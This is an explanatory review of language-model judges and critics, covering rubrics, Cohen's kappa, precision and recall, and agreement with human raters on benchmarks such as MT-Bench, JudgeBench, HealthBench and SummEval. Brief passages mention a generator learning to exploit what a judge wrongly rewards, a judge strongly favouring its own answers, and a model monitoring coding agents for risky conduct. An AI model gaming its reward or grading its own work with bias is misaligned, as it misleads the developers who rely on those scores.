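# How language-model judges and critics improve as models grow more capable

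## Model judges and critics, and how their strength is measured

A language-model judge is a language model that scores an answer or picks the better of two. A critic is a language model that writes out the specific flaws in a piece of work. Both are called evaluators, and the model whose work they examine is called the generator.

Developers use language models as evaluators because human evaluation is slow and expensive. A simple program can check a multiple-choice answer against a key, but it cannot tell a good essay from a bad one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM is short for large language model). It also made an early systematic comparison of model verdicts with human ones, partly on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions. The models being evaluated have improved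 a great deal since then, so the evaluators need to improve too. Whether they do depends on how their strength is defined and measured.

### What a judge does

Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot whether a train that leaves at 14:50 and takes 2 hours and 35 minutes will arrive in time for a connection at 17:20. Answer A is one correct sentence: the train gets in at 17:25, so the traveller will miss the connection by five minutes. Answer B is a friendly paragraph that wrongly gives the arrival time as 17:15, with reassurance that five minutes is enough to change platforms and a tip about checking the departure board.

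In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives the question with both answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Here A is the better answer, but a careless judge may pick B because it looks more helpful.

In single-answer grading, the judge receives the question and one answer, say B, and marks that answer from 1 to 10. The judge might give B a 2 if it works out the arrival time, and an 8 if it doesn't.

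Comparing 20 models in pairs takes 190 comparisons per question, while grading each answer alone takes 20 marks. But single marks can miss small differences between answers, and Zheng and colleagues expected them to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. Pairwise judging is central to collecting preferences, while single marks suit tasks that need an absolute standard, such as giving feedback to students, as *RealMath-Eval* (2026) notes.

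A rubric, an idea from educational testing, is a written list of criteria that makes the standard explicit. For the train question, it might give two points for the arrival time of 17:25, two for a warning that the connection will already have left, and one for a useful next step, such as taking a later train. Answer A earns four of the five points. Answer B earns none from a strict judge, but a lenient one might award the last point for the tip about the departure board, so using a rubric still requires some judgement.

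*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of rubric. Holistic rubrics use one overall mark, analytic rubrics use a separate mark for each dimension of quality, and atomic rubrics reduce every criterion to a yes or a no. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that research everyday questions, uses atomic rubrics. Its judge passes or fails a report on each criterion, and human annotators have assigned each criterion a weight. The score for a task is the total weight of the criteria passed divided by the total weight of all the criteria. The benchmark score is the unweighted average over tasks, so every task counts equally regardless of how many criteria it has.

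The judge may also receive a reference answer. A judge given the answer "17:25" only needs to compare it with the response, instead of calculating it. A reference can therefore remove work that would otherwise separate a strong judge from a weak one. A judge given a "rubric" may or may not have a reference answer. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) counts the official answer as part of the rubric, but many rubrics contain only criteria.

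### What a critic does with the same answers

A critic that reads Answer B should write something like: "The arrival time is wrong, because 14:50 plus 2 hours 35 minutes is 17:25. The connection leaves five minutes before the traveller arrives, so the advice about changing platforms is wrong too." For Answer A, it should report no error, or perhaps note that the answer offers no alternative train.

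*Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) defines critique ability as "the capacity to identify flaws in model responses to queries". In one example, the generator had to find the price per razor in a buy-one-get-one-free offer. It counted the price of both packs and got 75 cents. The critic pointed out that the second pack was free, recalculated the price as 25 cents, and marked the answer incorrect.

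In their test, the critic writes an analysis and then a verdict, and the researchers compare only the verdict with the known answer. This is easy to do at scale, but it tests the analysis only indirectly. A critic could mark Answer B "incorrect" because of its tone and get full credit without finding the arithmetic error. Measuring whether a critic locates flaws requires checking the flaws it names.

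### Where evaluators are used

Benchmarks are the most visible use of model judges. A judge grades every model's answers, and researchers rank the models by their grades. They have to use the same judge throughout, because switching judges partway through could be mistaken for a change in the models.

Evaluators also supply training signals. In reinforcement learning, a generator produces answers, each answer receives a number called a reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. In one set-up in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), a judge scores each response on a fixed scale, and a linear formula converts the score into the reward. Developers also train on model-generated preferences, a practice known as AI feedback. In either case, a judge's mistakes do more damage than in a benchmark, because the generator can learn to produce whatever the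 judge wrongly rewards.

OpenAI already runs a critic that reviews proposed changes to software. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the critic was handling more than 100,000 outside proposals a day by October 2025. OpenAI also has a model read its internal coding agents' finished sessions and pass suspicious cases to people, according to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026).

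### Three senses of "stronger"

A claim that stronger models make better evaluators can rest on any of three comparisons.

A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training sets. The effect of size is clearest when comparing models from the same family and generation that differ in little else. Commercial developers seldom publish parameter counts, so a model's price tier often serves as a proxy for its size.

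Model generation is a looser measure of strength. The 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) include three OpenAI models, GPT-4o (May 2024), GPT-4.1 (April 2025) and GPT-5.4 (March 2026). Between such releases, a developer may change the training data, the model's size, the training method and the behaviour it rewards, so an improvement across generations doesn't show which change helped.

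More reasoning means that the model works through the problem at greater length before giving a verdict. This is the easiest of the three to isolate, because the same model can run with reasoning on or off. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) makes this comparison with small models from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tests judges that handle images as well as text, does the same with the InternVL3.5 family. For Qwen3-VL, however, it compares separately trained "thinking" and "non-thinking" variants, so the training differs along with the reasoning. Effort settings also aren't comparable across companies, because one developer's "high" may mean far more computation than another's.

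There are good reasons to expect the three trends to differ. In the train question, a model that must answer at once may get the sum wrong, and a few lines of working would fix that. But if the verdict depends on whether the 17:20 runs on Sundays, working doesn't help a judge that lacks the timetable. A larger model may have learned the fact in training, and a newer one may have been trained on a later timetable. If both answers are correct and differ only in warmth, there is nothing to work out, and more reasoning might produce only a longer defence of the judge's first impression. A new generation could still change the verdict, because its developer trained it towards different preferences.

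The senses also interact. A large model may do the sum correctly at once and gain nothing from extra reasoning, while a small model gains a lot. If both are given a reference answer, they may do equally well, and all three trends could look flat.

Some studies therefore vary one thing at a time. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, compares smaller and larger judges within OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family and separately varies their reasoning effort. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) examines fast "decision models" that return a verdict without writing any text. If a small decision model does worse than a leading judge, the cause could be its size or its lack of reasoning, so Subramanian uses a general-purpose model with the same number of parameters as a control, and runs it with and without reasoning. Norman and colleagues suppressed built-in reasoning in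 the seven judges that had it, so their comparison of model generations leaves out the reasoning that users of the newer models would normally get.

### Preference labels and correctness labels

Researchers measure a judge by comparing its verdicts with labels they treat as correct. These labels come in two kinds, and a judge can do well on one kind and badly on the other.

A preference label records which of two answers a person or a model preferred. MT-Bench has preference labels from human experts. A correctness label records which answer is right, as determined by an answer key, a test or a proof. Luo and colleagues determine correctness by checking numerical answers against an answer key for school mathematics and by running unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves as it should) for programming. JudgeBench, a set of 350 answer pairs used in many recent studies, also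 has correctness labels.

A hurried reader might prefer Answer B, and a judge that picked B would then agree with the preference label but be wrong about the train. Agreement with preferences also has a ceiling, because people disagree with one another and no judge can match all of them. A judge that became better at catching errors might even agree less with raters who miss those errors. Correctness labels avoid this problem, apart from mistakes in the answer key, but they exist only for questions with a checkable answer. Expert marks on a mathematical proof fall between the two, because the expert is judging correctness but the label is still one person's judgment.

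### Exact match and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of a judge is exact match, the share of items on which its verdict equals the human label. Norman and colleagues follow a common convention by leaving out items the human rater called a tie.

Exact match gives credit for luck. Cohen's kappa, usually written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

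Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each assigned verdicts at random while keeping their own overall proportion of each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the chance level, and a negative value means agreement below it.

Suppose two raters each pass or fail the same 100 answers and agree on 80 of them. If each rater passes 50, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 for a shared pass plus 0.5 × 0.5 for a shared fail, or 0.50. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

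In the lopsided case, each rater passes 85. Chance agreement is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.22.

| | Even labels | Lopsided labels |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters pass | 40 | 75 |
| Both raters fail | 40 | 5 |
| Raters disagree | 20 | 20 |
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.745 |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.22 |

The lower figure reflects how little the lopsided raters agree on which answers fail. Each fails 15 answers, but only five of those are the same. If each passed 90 answers and they still agreed on 80, they would have no fails in common, and kappa would drop to about −0.11.

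Exact match can greatly overstate a judge's ability. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) used a sample of 200 proofs, 71.5% of which human graders had failed. A judge that failed every proof without reading it would therefore score 71.5% on exact match, but its kappa would be 0 because its chance agreement would also be 71.5%.

Kappa depends on the mix of labels, so a kappa of 0.5 on each of two benchmarks need not reflect equal skill. Lopsided labels raise chance agreement, as the worked example shows, although Norman and colleagues write that balanced labels do. If a study drops ties from exact match but keeps them in kappa, the gap between the two figures reflects the ties as well as chance agreement. The usual descriptions of kappa values, such as "moderate" for 0.41 to 0.60 and "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80, are conventions with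 little evidence behind them.

### Recall and precision

Critics need different measures, because a critic can err by missing flaws or by inventing them. Suppose a program contains ten bugs, and a critic reports twelve problems: six real bugs and six false alarms. Its recall, the share of real flaws it finds, is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Its precision, the share of its reports that are real, is 6 out of 12, or 50%.

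Suppose a critic is reviewing work that contains ten real problems. Telling it to report only problems it is certain of might shorten its list to four, all real. That would raise its precision to 100% and lower its recall to 40% without any change to the model. A critic that flagged every line would have perfect recall but be useless. Neither number means much alone, and a stronger critic improves one without lowering the other.

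The right balance between precision and recall depends on who handles the reports. Trębacz and colleagues value a reported bug at the chance that it is real times the savings from catching it, minus the effort of checking it, minus the chance that it is false times the harm of a false alarm. If catching a real bug saves an hour, checking takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten, then the average report saves 20 minutes at 50% precision. At 10% precision it loses 8 minutes, so programmers have good reason to stop reading the reports. OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in its deployed reviewer for this reason. For automatic checks during training, it prioritizes catching mistakes and tolerates more false alarms.

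Measuring recall also requires a complete list of the real flaws, which nobody has for ordinary software. Researchers can instead plant bugs or use ones that people have already found. But a critic that finds a real bug missing from the list gets no credit for it, and its measured precision may fall, unless a person checks the report.

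## Agreement with human raters across judge generations

### GPT-4 and the MT-Bench votes

The case for model judges rests largely on a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, in which GPT-4 agreed with people on more than 80% of chat comparisons. Six models answered the MT-Bench questions, each of which has a follow-up. They ranged from LLaMA-13B, which had no training as a chat assistant, to GPT-4. Fifty-eight people, most of them graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 also judged each pair, once in each order, and if its choice changed, the researchers recorded a tie.

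Agreement here means the probability that two randomly chosen raters, such as GPT-4 and a person, give the same verdict on a random question. Counting only cases where both raters picked a winner, GPT-4 and a person agreed 85% of the time on the opening questions, and two people agreed 81% of the time. With ties counted, those figures drop to 66% and 63%, and the figures for the follow-up questions are 66% and 67%. GPT-4 therefore agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but the widely quoted "over 80%" excludes ties. It also averages over easy and hard comparisons. Agreement rose from about 70% when the two competing models were well matched to almost 100% when one was far better.

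The same study has some early evidence that weaker judges agree with people less often. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with users 87% of the time when ties were left out, compared with 83% for GPT-3.5 and 84% for an early Claude. The gap was wider with ties counted, at 64% for GPT-4, 54% for GPT-3.5 and 53% for Claude. The weaker judges changed their verdicts more often when the order of the two answers changed, and leaving out ties hid most of this inconsistency.

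### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine companies, in 118 runs that produced about 541,000 judgments. The judges were released between April 2024 (Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B) and March 2026, and all used the same prompt template. One set of runs measured agreement with the labels, and the others measured consistency and bias by repeating items or swapping the order of the answers.

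The study used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, the 350 pairs in JudgeBench, and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for models that score answers during training. Each RewardBench pair has a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer. The standard software always shows the chosen answer first, so every label is "A". Kappa is then 0 for any judge, because a judge's agreement with these labels equals the agreement expected by chance. Norman and colleagues shuffled the order to avoid this.

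The table gives their kappas for model lines with more than one generation.

| Judge | Released | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.745 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.451 | 0.487 | 0.809 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.396 | 0.325 | 0.622 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | April 2025 | 0.432 | 0.466 | 0.795 |
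| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 0.376 | 0.372 | 0.798 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 0.447 | 0.603 | 0.830 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 0.440 | 0.633 | 0.886 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.484 | 0.782 | 0.871 |

The contrast is sharpest for OpenAI's flagship models, whose kappa barely changes on MT-Bench in two years but nearly doubles on JudgeBench. The Google and Anthropic models improve by 0.06 and 0.04 on MT-Bench, and by 0.24 and 0.15 on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model than Sonnet 4.6, has the highest JudgeBench kappa, at 0.875.

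A newer model isn't always a better judge, though. GPT-5.4-mini did worse than GPT-4.1-mini on both MT-Bench and JudgeBench, and ranked last of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, possibly because it ran without its built-in reasoning. GPT-5.4 and some other judges also ran without theirs, whereas GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 don't have built-in reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro could still use up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) for reasoning, so comparisons between companies aren't made under quite the same conditions.

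The study gives no margins of error. With 350 pairs, a JudgeBench kappa near 0.5 is uncertain by roughly 0.09 either way. The rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 is far too big to be noise, but the rise from GPT-4.1 is less certain.

### Why JudgeBench shows the trend and MT-Bench hides it

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) requires a judge to work out which of two answers is right. The researchers collected hard questions with known answers in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept those that GPT-4o got right at least once and wrong at least once. Each pair has one right and one wrong answer, and because GPT-4o wrote both, their style reveals little about which is right.

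A judge's score on these pairs is close to its score on the underlying questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% of the questions and picked the right answer in 64.3% of the pairs, while GPT-4o solved 54.6% and judged 56.6% correctly. Newer models solve more such problems and, as expected, judge them better. Reasoning also helps. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% at low reasoning effort, 76.6% at medium and 80.9% at high. GPT-5.4, which scored 0.606 with reasoning off, would therefore probably have scored higher with it on.

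On MT-Bench, by contrast, people disagree often enough to limit how well any judge can agree with them. If chance agreement is one third, the 63% and 67% agreement between two people with ties counted corresponds to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.50. Of the 21 judges, 17 fall between 0.43 and 0.51. These judges already agree with a person about as well as another person does, so a stronger judge has little room to improve. The answers also come from 2023 chatbots that differed greatly in quality, and GPT-4 could already pick the better answer when the gap was large. Many of the remaining disagreements are presumably matters of taste.

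JudgeBench may exaggerate the trend somewhat. Its pairs come from questions on which GPT-4o was unreliable, which puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage as a judge. When Tan and colleagues built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's accuracy fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%. Some of the jump from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 is therefore probably an artefact of how the pairs were chosen, but this can't explain the gains at Google and Anthropic. JudgeBench's pairs have also been public since 2024, so later models may have seen them in training, and Norman and colleagues did not test for this.

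### How much of the gap is chance

Norman and colleagues emphasize that exact match is higher than kappa, by 34 to 41 points for every judge on MT-Bench. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they estimate at about one third because the benchmark has three labels (A, B and tie).

The arithmetic doesn't support this. Gemini 3.1 Pro has an exact match of 0.849. With chance agreement of one third, its kappa should be:

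(0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) ≈ 0.77

The reported kappa is 0.511. If correcting for chance alone explained the drop from an agreement rate of 0.849, chance agreement would have to be about 0.69, which would require one label to account for around four in five verdicts. MT-Bench's labels are much more evenly split than that.

A better explanation is that exact match leaves out human ties, while kappa appears to keep them. Ties are common in this data. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) drew 4,000 pairs from the MT-Bench human judgments and set aside 900 (22.5%) as ties.

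Suppose Norman and colleagues' data has the same share of ties (22.5%), and a judge never declares a tie but matches people on 85% of the other comparisons. Its agreement over all comparisons is 0.85 × 0.775, or about 0.66. If A and B are equally common, chance agreement is about 0.39. Kappa is then (0.66 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39), or 0.44, which is close to what most of the 21 judges scored. Similarly, GPT-4's 66% agreement in the 2023 figures, with ties counted, converts to a kappa of about 0.49.

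On the comparisons without ties, only two labels remain, so chance agreement is about one half and Gemini's 0.849 agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.70. Chance therefore accounts for about 15 points of Gemini's 34-point gap, and ties account for the other 19. The advice to distrust a bare "85% agreement" still holds, but mainly because judges tend to name a winner where people saw none.

Something similar may have happened on JudgeBench, whose labels include no ties. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher there than Claude Opus 4.6 on exact match (0.964 to 0.956) but lower on kappa (0.841 to 0.875). All four numbers would follow if exact match also left out pairs that the judge called a tie, and if Gemini called about 5% of pairs ties and Opus about 2%. None of this undermines the comparison across generations, since Norman and colleagues calculated every judge's kappa the same way.

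### Why judges change rank

Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 ranks seventeenth on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks in the top three on all three benchmarks.

Some of this reshuffling means very little, because the judges ranked fifth and fifteenth on MT-Bench differ by only 0.03 in kappa. The handling of ties also affects rank. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B have almost the same exact-match scores on MT-Bench (0.843 and 0.841), but Llama's kappa is 0.025 higher, which puts it eight places ahead. Llama's drop on JudgeBench is more substantial, to a kappa of 0.283 against 0.633 for Sonnet 4, because JudgeBench requires solving hard problems and matching people's taste in chat answers doesn't.

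Judges also give different weight to the qualities of an answer. Cao and colleagues had 21 judges, with between 0.8 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, pick the better of two answers and compare the same answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and correctness. After two judges with severe position bias were left out, even judges that picked different winners agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two replies to a question about home workouts. All 19 rated the second reply more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer on insight rated the first more insightful, but they differed over which quality mattered more.

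A judge's priorities can change between model generations. Google's Gemma 3 27B weights empathy above correctness, while Gemma 4 31B weights instruction-following above correctness. Whether such a change raises agreement with human raters depends on what those raters cared about.

Cao and colleagues tested this by keeping each judge's attribute comparisons and learning new weights for them from each dataset's labels. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Within Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, agreement also rose with model size. Before reweighting, it was 63.8% for the model with 4 billion parameters, 66.7% for 9 billion and 70.8% for 27 billion. The new weights raised the smallest model to 69.5%, close to the largest model's original score, and the largest to 74.3%.

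Judges mostly agree about the individual qualities of the answers they compare, but correctness is a partial exception. When two judges picked different winners, they agreed only 66% of the time about which answer had the more correct final result. Weighting the criteria differently can't fix a judge's misreading of the mathematics, which is why a judge's capability matters more on JudgeBench.

### When the judge has the answer

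Results also change when judges have a reference answer. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 judges on 1,994 answers to questions about documents. The judges and three annotators with relevant expertise compared each answer with a reference and rated it right, partly right or wrong. The annotators agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.80.

Mixtral 8x22B was the best judge, with a kappa of 0.81, although it came last on JudgeBench in Norman and colleagues' study. Comparing an answer with a reference evidently doesn't take much problem-solving ability. Newer models also didn't reliably do better. GPT-4 scored 0.723, GPT-4o 0.728 and GPT-4.1 0.792, but GPT-5-chat scored 0.720.

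Agreement with human raters increased with model size only up to a point. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, kappa rose from 0.730 with 8 billion parameters to 0.798 with 70 billion, then slipped to 0.790 with 405 billion. Han and colleagues conclude that training matters more than size. That is plausible, but they didn't vary the two separately.

Four judges agreed with the annotators more closely than the annotators agreed with one another. Han and colleagues suggest that these judges may be more reliable than any single person, or that they may miss subtleties that lead people to disagree. The differences are tiny, at most 0.012 in kappa.

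### Physicians and HealthBench

Medicine provides the largest set of expert labels. In HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for medical chatbots, a grader decides whether an answer meets a written criterion, such as advising the user to seek emergency care. The data OpenAI used to check this grader contain 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 pairs of an answer and a criterion (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*).

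OpenAI's grader, GPT-4.1, reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro F1 averages the F1 for "met" with the F1 for "not met". This prevents a lenient grader from scoring well. A grader that always answered "met" would match the physicians' verdict 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians roughly as well as they agreed with one another.

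Later graders haven't clearly done better. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for Gemma 4 31B on the same cases, against 0.672 for a physician compared with colleagues. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) adapts the benchmark for Japan. On 52 cases that overlap with OpenAI's data, its English-language graders scored 0.667 to 0.674, below the 0.728 that physicians reached with one another. The sample is small, but the result suggests that whether a grader matches physicians depends partly on which cases a study includes.

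Two graders can also agree with physicians about equally well and still give different scores. *MeditronFO* graded one of OpenAI's open models and compared the results with the scores OpenAI had published using GPT-4.1. Its grader gave scores 6.4 points lower on the criteria that physicians had agreed on, but higher scores on the full benchmark. The paper therefore rules out comparing its scores with published ones.

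Any grader may have little room to improve, because physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in how strict individual physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation and the criterion explained 15.8%, while the rest depended on the particular case. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times higher when the question was ambiguous or left out information, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer questions could therefore raise agreement a little, although ambiguity and missing information explain only about 3% of the variation.

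### Newer judges

Studies from the second half of 2026 use more recent judges, but most test one or two models on one task, so their results reflect the task more than progress between judges. Agreement is high when judges have something definite to check. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a test of recall on obscure topics, GPT-5.6-Sol agreed with graduate annotators with kappas from 0.815 to 0.877. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents know when not to act, GPT-5.4 agreed with the human majority on 97.1% of 277 responses. The smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed on 87.7%.

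Agreement is somewhat lower in legal research. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) reports kappas of 0.726 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.715 for GPT-5.4 against expert labels. It still chose GPT-5.4 as its judge because that model's errors were nearly balanced, while Gemini wrongly failed about three items for every one it wrongly passed. An answer had to pass every item on its rubric, so a judge biased in one direction would have distorted the final scores.

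A newer flagship model can agree with human raters less than an older open model does. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) compared four judges with human annotators on 30 questions. GPT-5 had the lowest agreement on every component, behind Llama 3.1 70B. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest agreement overall.

The judges in that study agreed with the human majority more than the annotators agreed with one another, but the researchers warn against reading much into this. A majority vote cancels out some individual mistakes, so it is easier to agree with than a single annotator. Suppose three annotators and a judge are each right 80% of the time, independently, on yes-or-no questions. Two annotators agree 68% of the time. The judge agrees with the majority of the three 74% of the time, although it is no more accurate than they are. *When Agreement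 Hides Disagreement* (2026) therefore compares each judge with a matched human baseline as well as with the ordinary agreement between people. Zheng and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing GPT-4 with one person at a time.

The weakest recent results come from open-ended clinical questions. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 compare medical AI tools in the same head-to-head format that clinical specialists used. The judges generally agreed with the specialists about which tool was best, but not about the order of the rest. Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. On this measure, Gemini averaged 0.467, Claude 0.267 and GPT-5.5 −0.200. The researchers attributed GPT-5.5's result to a strong preference for its own answers. Using a panel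 of models didn't help, as the panel averaged −0.067.

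## Which humans a judge agrees with

An agreement score depends on both the judge and the human raters it is compared with. The same judge can get a very different score with a different panel, so the flat trend on MT-Bench may reflect the people who voted as much as the judges. Interpreting a score requires knowing how closely the raters agree with one another and what influences their ratings.

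### The ceiling set by human disagreement

Suppose five people rate many summaries from 1 to 5, and a judge's scores are compared with the average human rating for each summary. Agreement is usually measured by correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of scores fall on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Even a judge that perfectly predicted people's average opinion of each summary would score below 1, because five ratings give only a noisy estimate of that opinion. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) defines the ceiling on a judge's correlation as the value this perfect predictor would reach.

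When every item has the same number of raters, the ceiling depends on R₁, the correlation between two single raters. A standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

R_k = k × R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × R₁)

The highest correlation a judge can be expected to reach with the average rating of k humans is the square root of that average's reliability, R_k. If any two raters correlate at 0.5, the average of five has a reliability of 2.5 / 3, or about 0.83, so the ceiling is about 0.91.

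A typical person's correlation is much lower than 0.91. One rater's expected correlation with the average of the other four is √(R₁ × R₄), here √(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.63. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) therefore estimates both figures. A judge at 0.63 predicts the panel about as well as a typical member does, and a judge between 0.63 and 0.91 does better.

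Clearer instructions can raise the limit on how closely models agree with humans. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) classified texts from 14 political science studies and had 13 models do the same under the same written rules. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for several raters and for ordered scales. On the seven tasks with higher human agreement, the three researchers averaged 0.61 with one another, and every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven tasks, the researchers averaged only 0.28 with one another, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44 with them.

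For one task, they then wrote more explicit rules, which raised their own agreement from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64, but Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse than before, perhaps because the new rules were more complex. Some of the benefit of a stronger judge may therefore appear only once the task is well defined.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same summaries

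SummEval is a dataset of 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles, written by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) scored the same summaries with six of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and compared the scores with the experts' average ratings and with the crowdworkers'. The table gives correlations averaged over the four qualities.

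| Judge size (parameters) | Experts | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.133 | 0.031 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.405 | 0.019 |
| 3 billion | 0.321 | 0.052 |
| 7 billion | 0.484 | 0.053 |
| 14 billion | 0.489 | 0.035 |
| 32 billion | 0.550 | 0.039 |
| One panel member against the rest | 0.761 | 0.622 |

Larger judges are much better at predicting the experts' ratings but no better at predicting the crowdworkers'. Their predictions of the experts do get worse at 3 billion parameters, which Narayanan attributes to prompt sensitivity. Noise in the crowd ratings can't explain the lack of improvement on crowdworkers, because the crowdworkers predict one another well and the ceiling for predicting their average rating is about 0.91.

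As a control, Narayanan tested how well the experts' average ratings predict the crowd's. Across the four qualities, the correlation is 0.006 to 0.072, compared with 0.025 to 0.073 for the largest judge. A judge that reproduced the experts' ratings perfectly would therefore still fail to predict the crowd's.

The experts and the crowdworkers were responding to different things. The system that wrote a summary explains 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% in the crowdworkers', which is no more than chance would produce. The source article explains 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, against about 6% by chance. The crowdworkers were consistent, but their ratings can't be used to compare summarisation systems. Narayanan doesn't conclude that the crowdworkers were careless, or that the experts were right.

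This result comes from one dataset, one model family and one prompt template. The crowdworkers rated once, whereas the experts rated twice and saw one another's first scores before the second round. The experts' alpha rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second, while the crowdworkers' was 0.49. Some of the experts' consistency therefore comes from the procedure, which makes 0.761 a demanding standard for a judge that was not shown the other raters' scores.

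Elsewhere the split between experts and other raters is less extreme. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compares ratings of emotional support from chatbots, measuring agreement with a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. The average lay rating agreed with the average expert rating at 0.41 to 0.53, depending on which quality was rated, while two model judges agreed with the experts at 0.63 to 0.72. Narayanan also cites an earlier study of machine translation in which automatic metrics could track professional translators better than crowdworkers did.

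A judge's scores can also differ from experts' ratings even when its internal activations contain much of the information needed to match them. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, tested Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B on SummEval. Both models' agreement with the experts was 0.48 to 0.64 on three qualities, but −0.42 and −0.11 on fluency. The researchers suspect that their rubric caused the poor fluency results, because it asked for text free of formatting problems and SummEval's summaries are all in lower case. When they trained simple classifiers on the judges' internal activations to predict the experts' fluency ratings, the predictions agreed with the experts at 0.56 and 0.60.

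### Pooled labels and contested items

Comparing a judge with a pooled label, such as an average or a median, gives it the same advantage over individual raters as comparing it with a majority vote. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.715 between a judge and the average of 16 experts, while pairs of experts averaged 0.158. By the formula above, one expert would correlate at about 0.34 with the average of the other 15. The judge's correlation is still higher, but averaging accounts for about a third of the apparent gap.

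*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* examines this problem in three software benchmarks. They contain 1,163 code summaries with three ratings each, 400 commit messages (notes describing a change to a program) with six ratings each, and 124 code snippets with nine readability ratings each. The researchers compared each judge with the median human rating, and each person with the median of the other raters.

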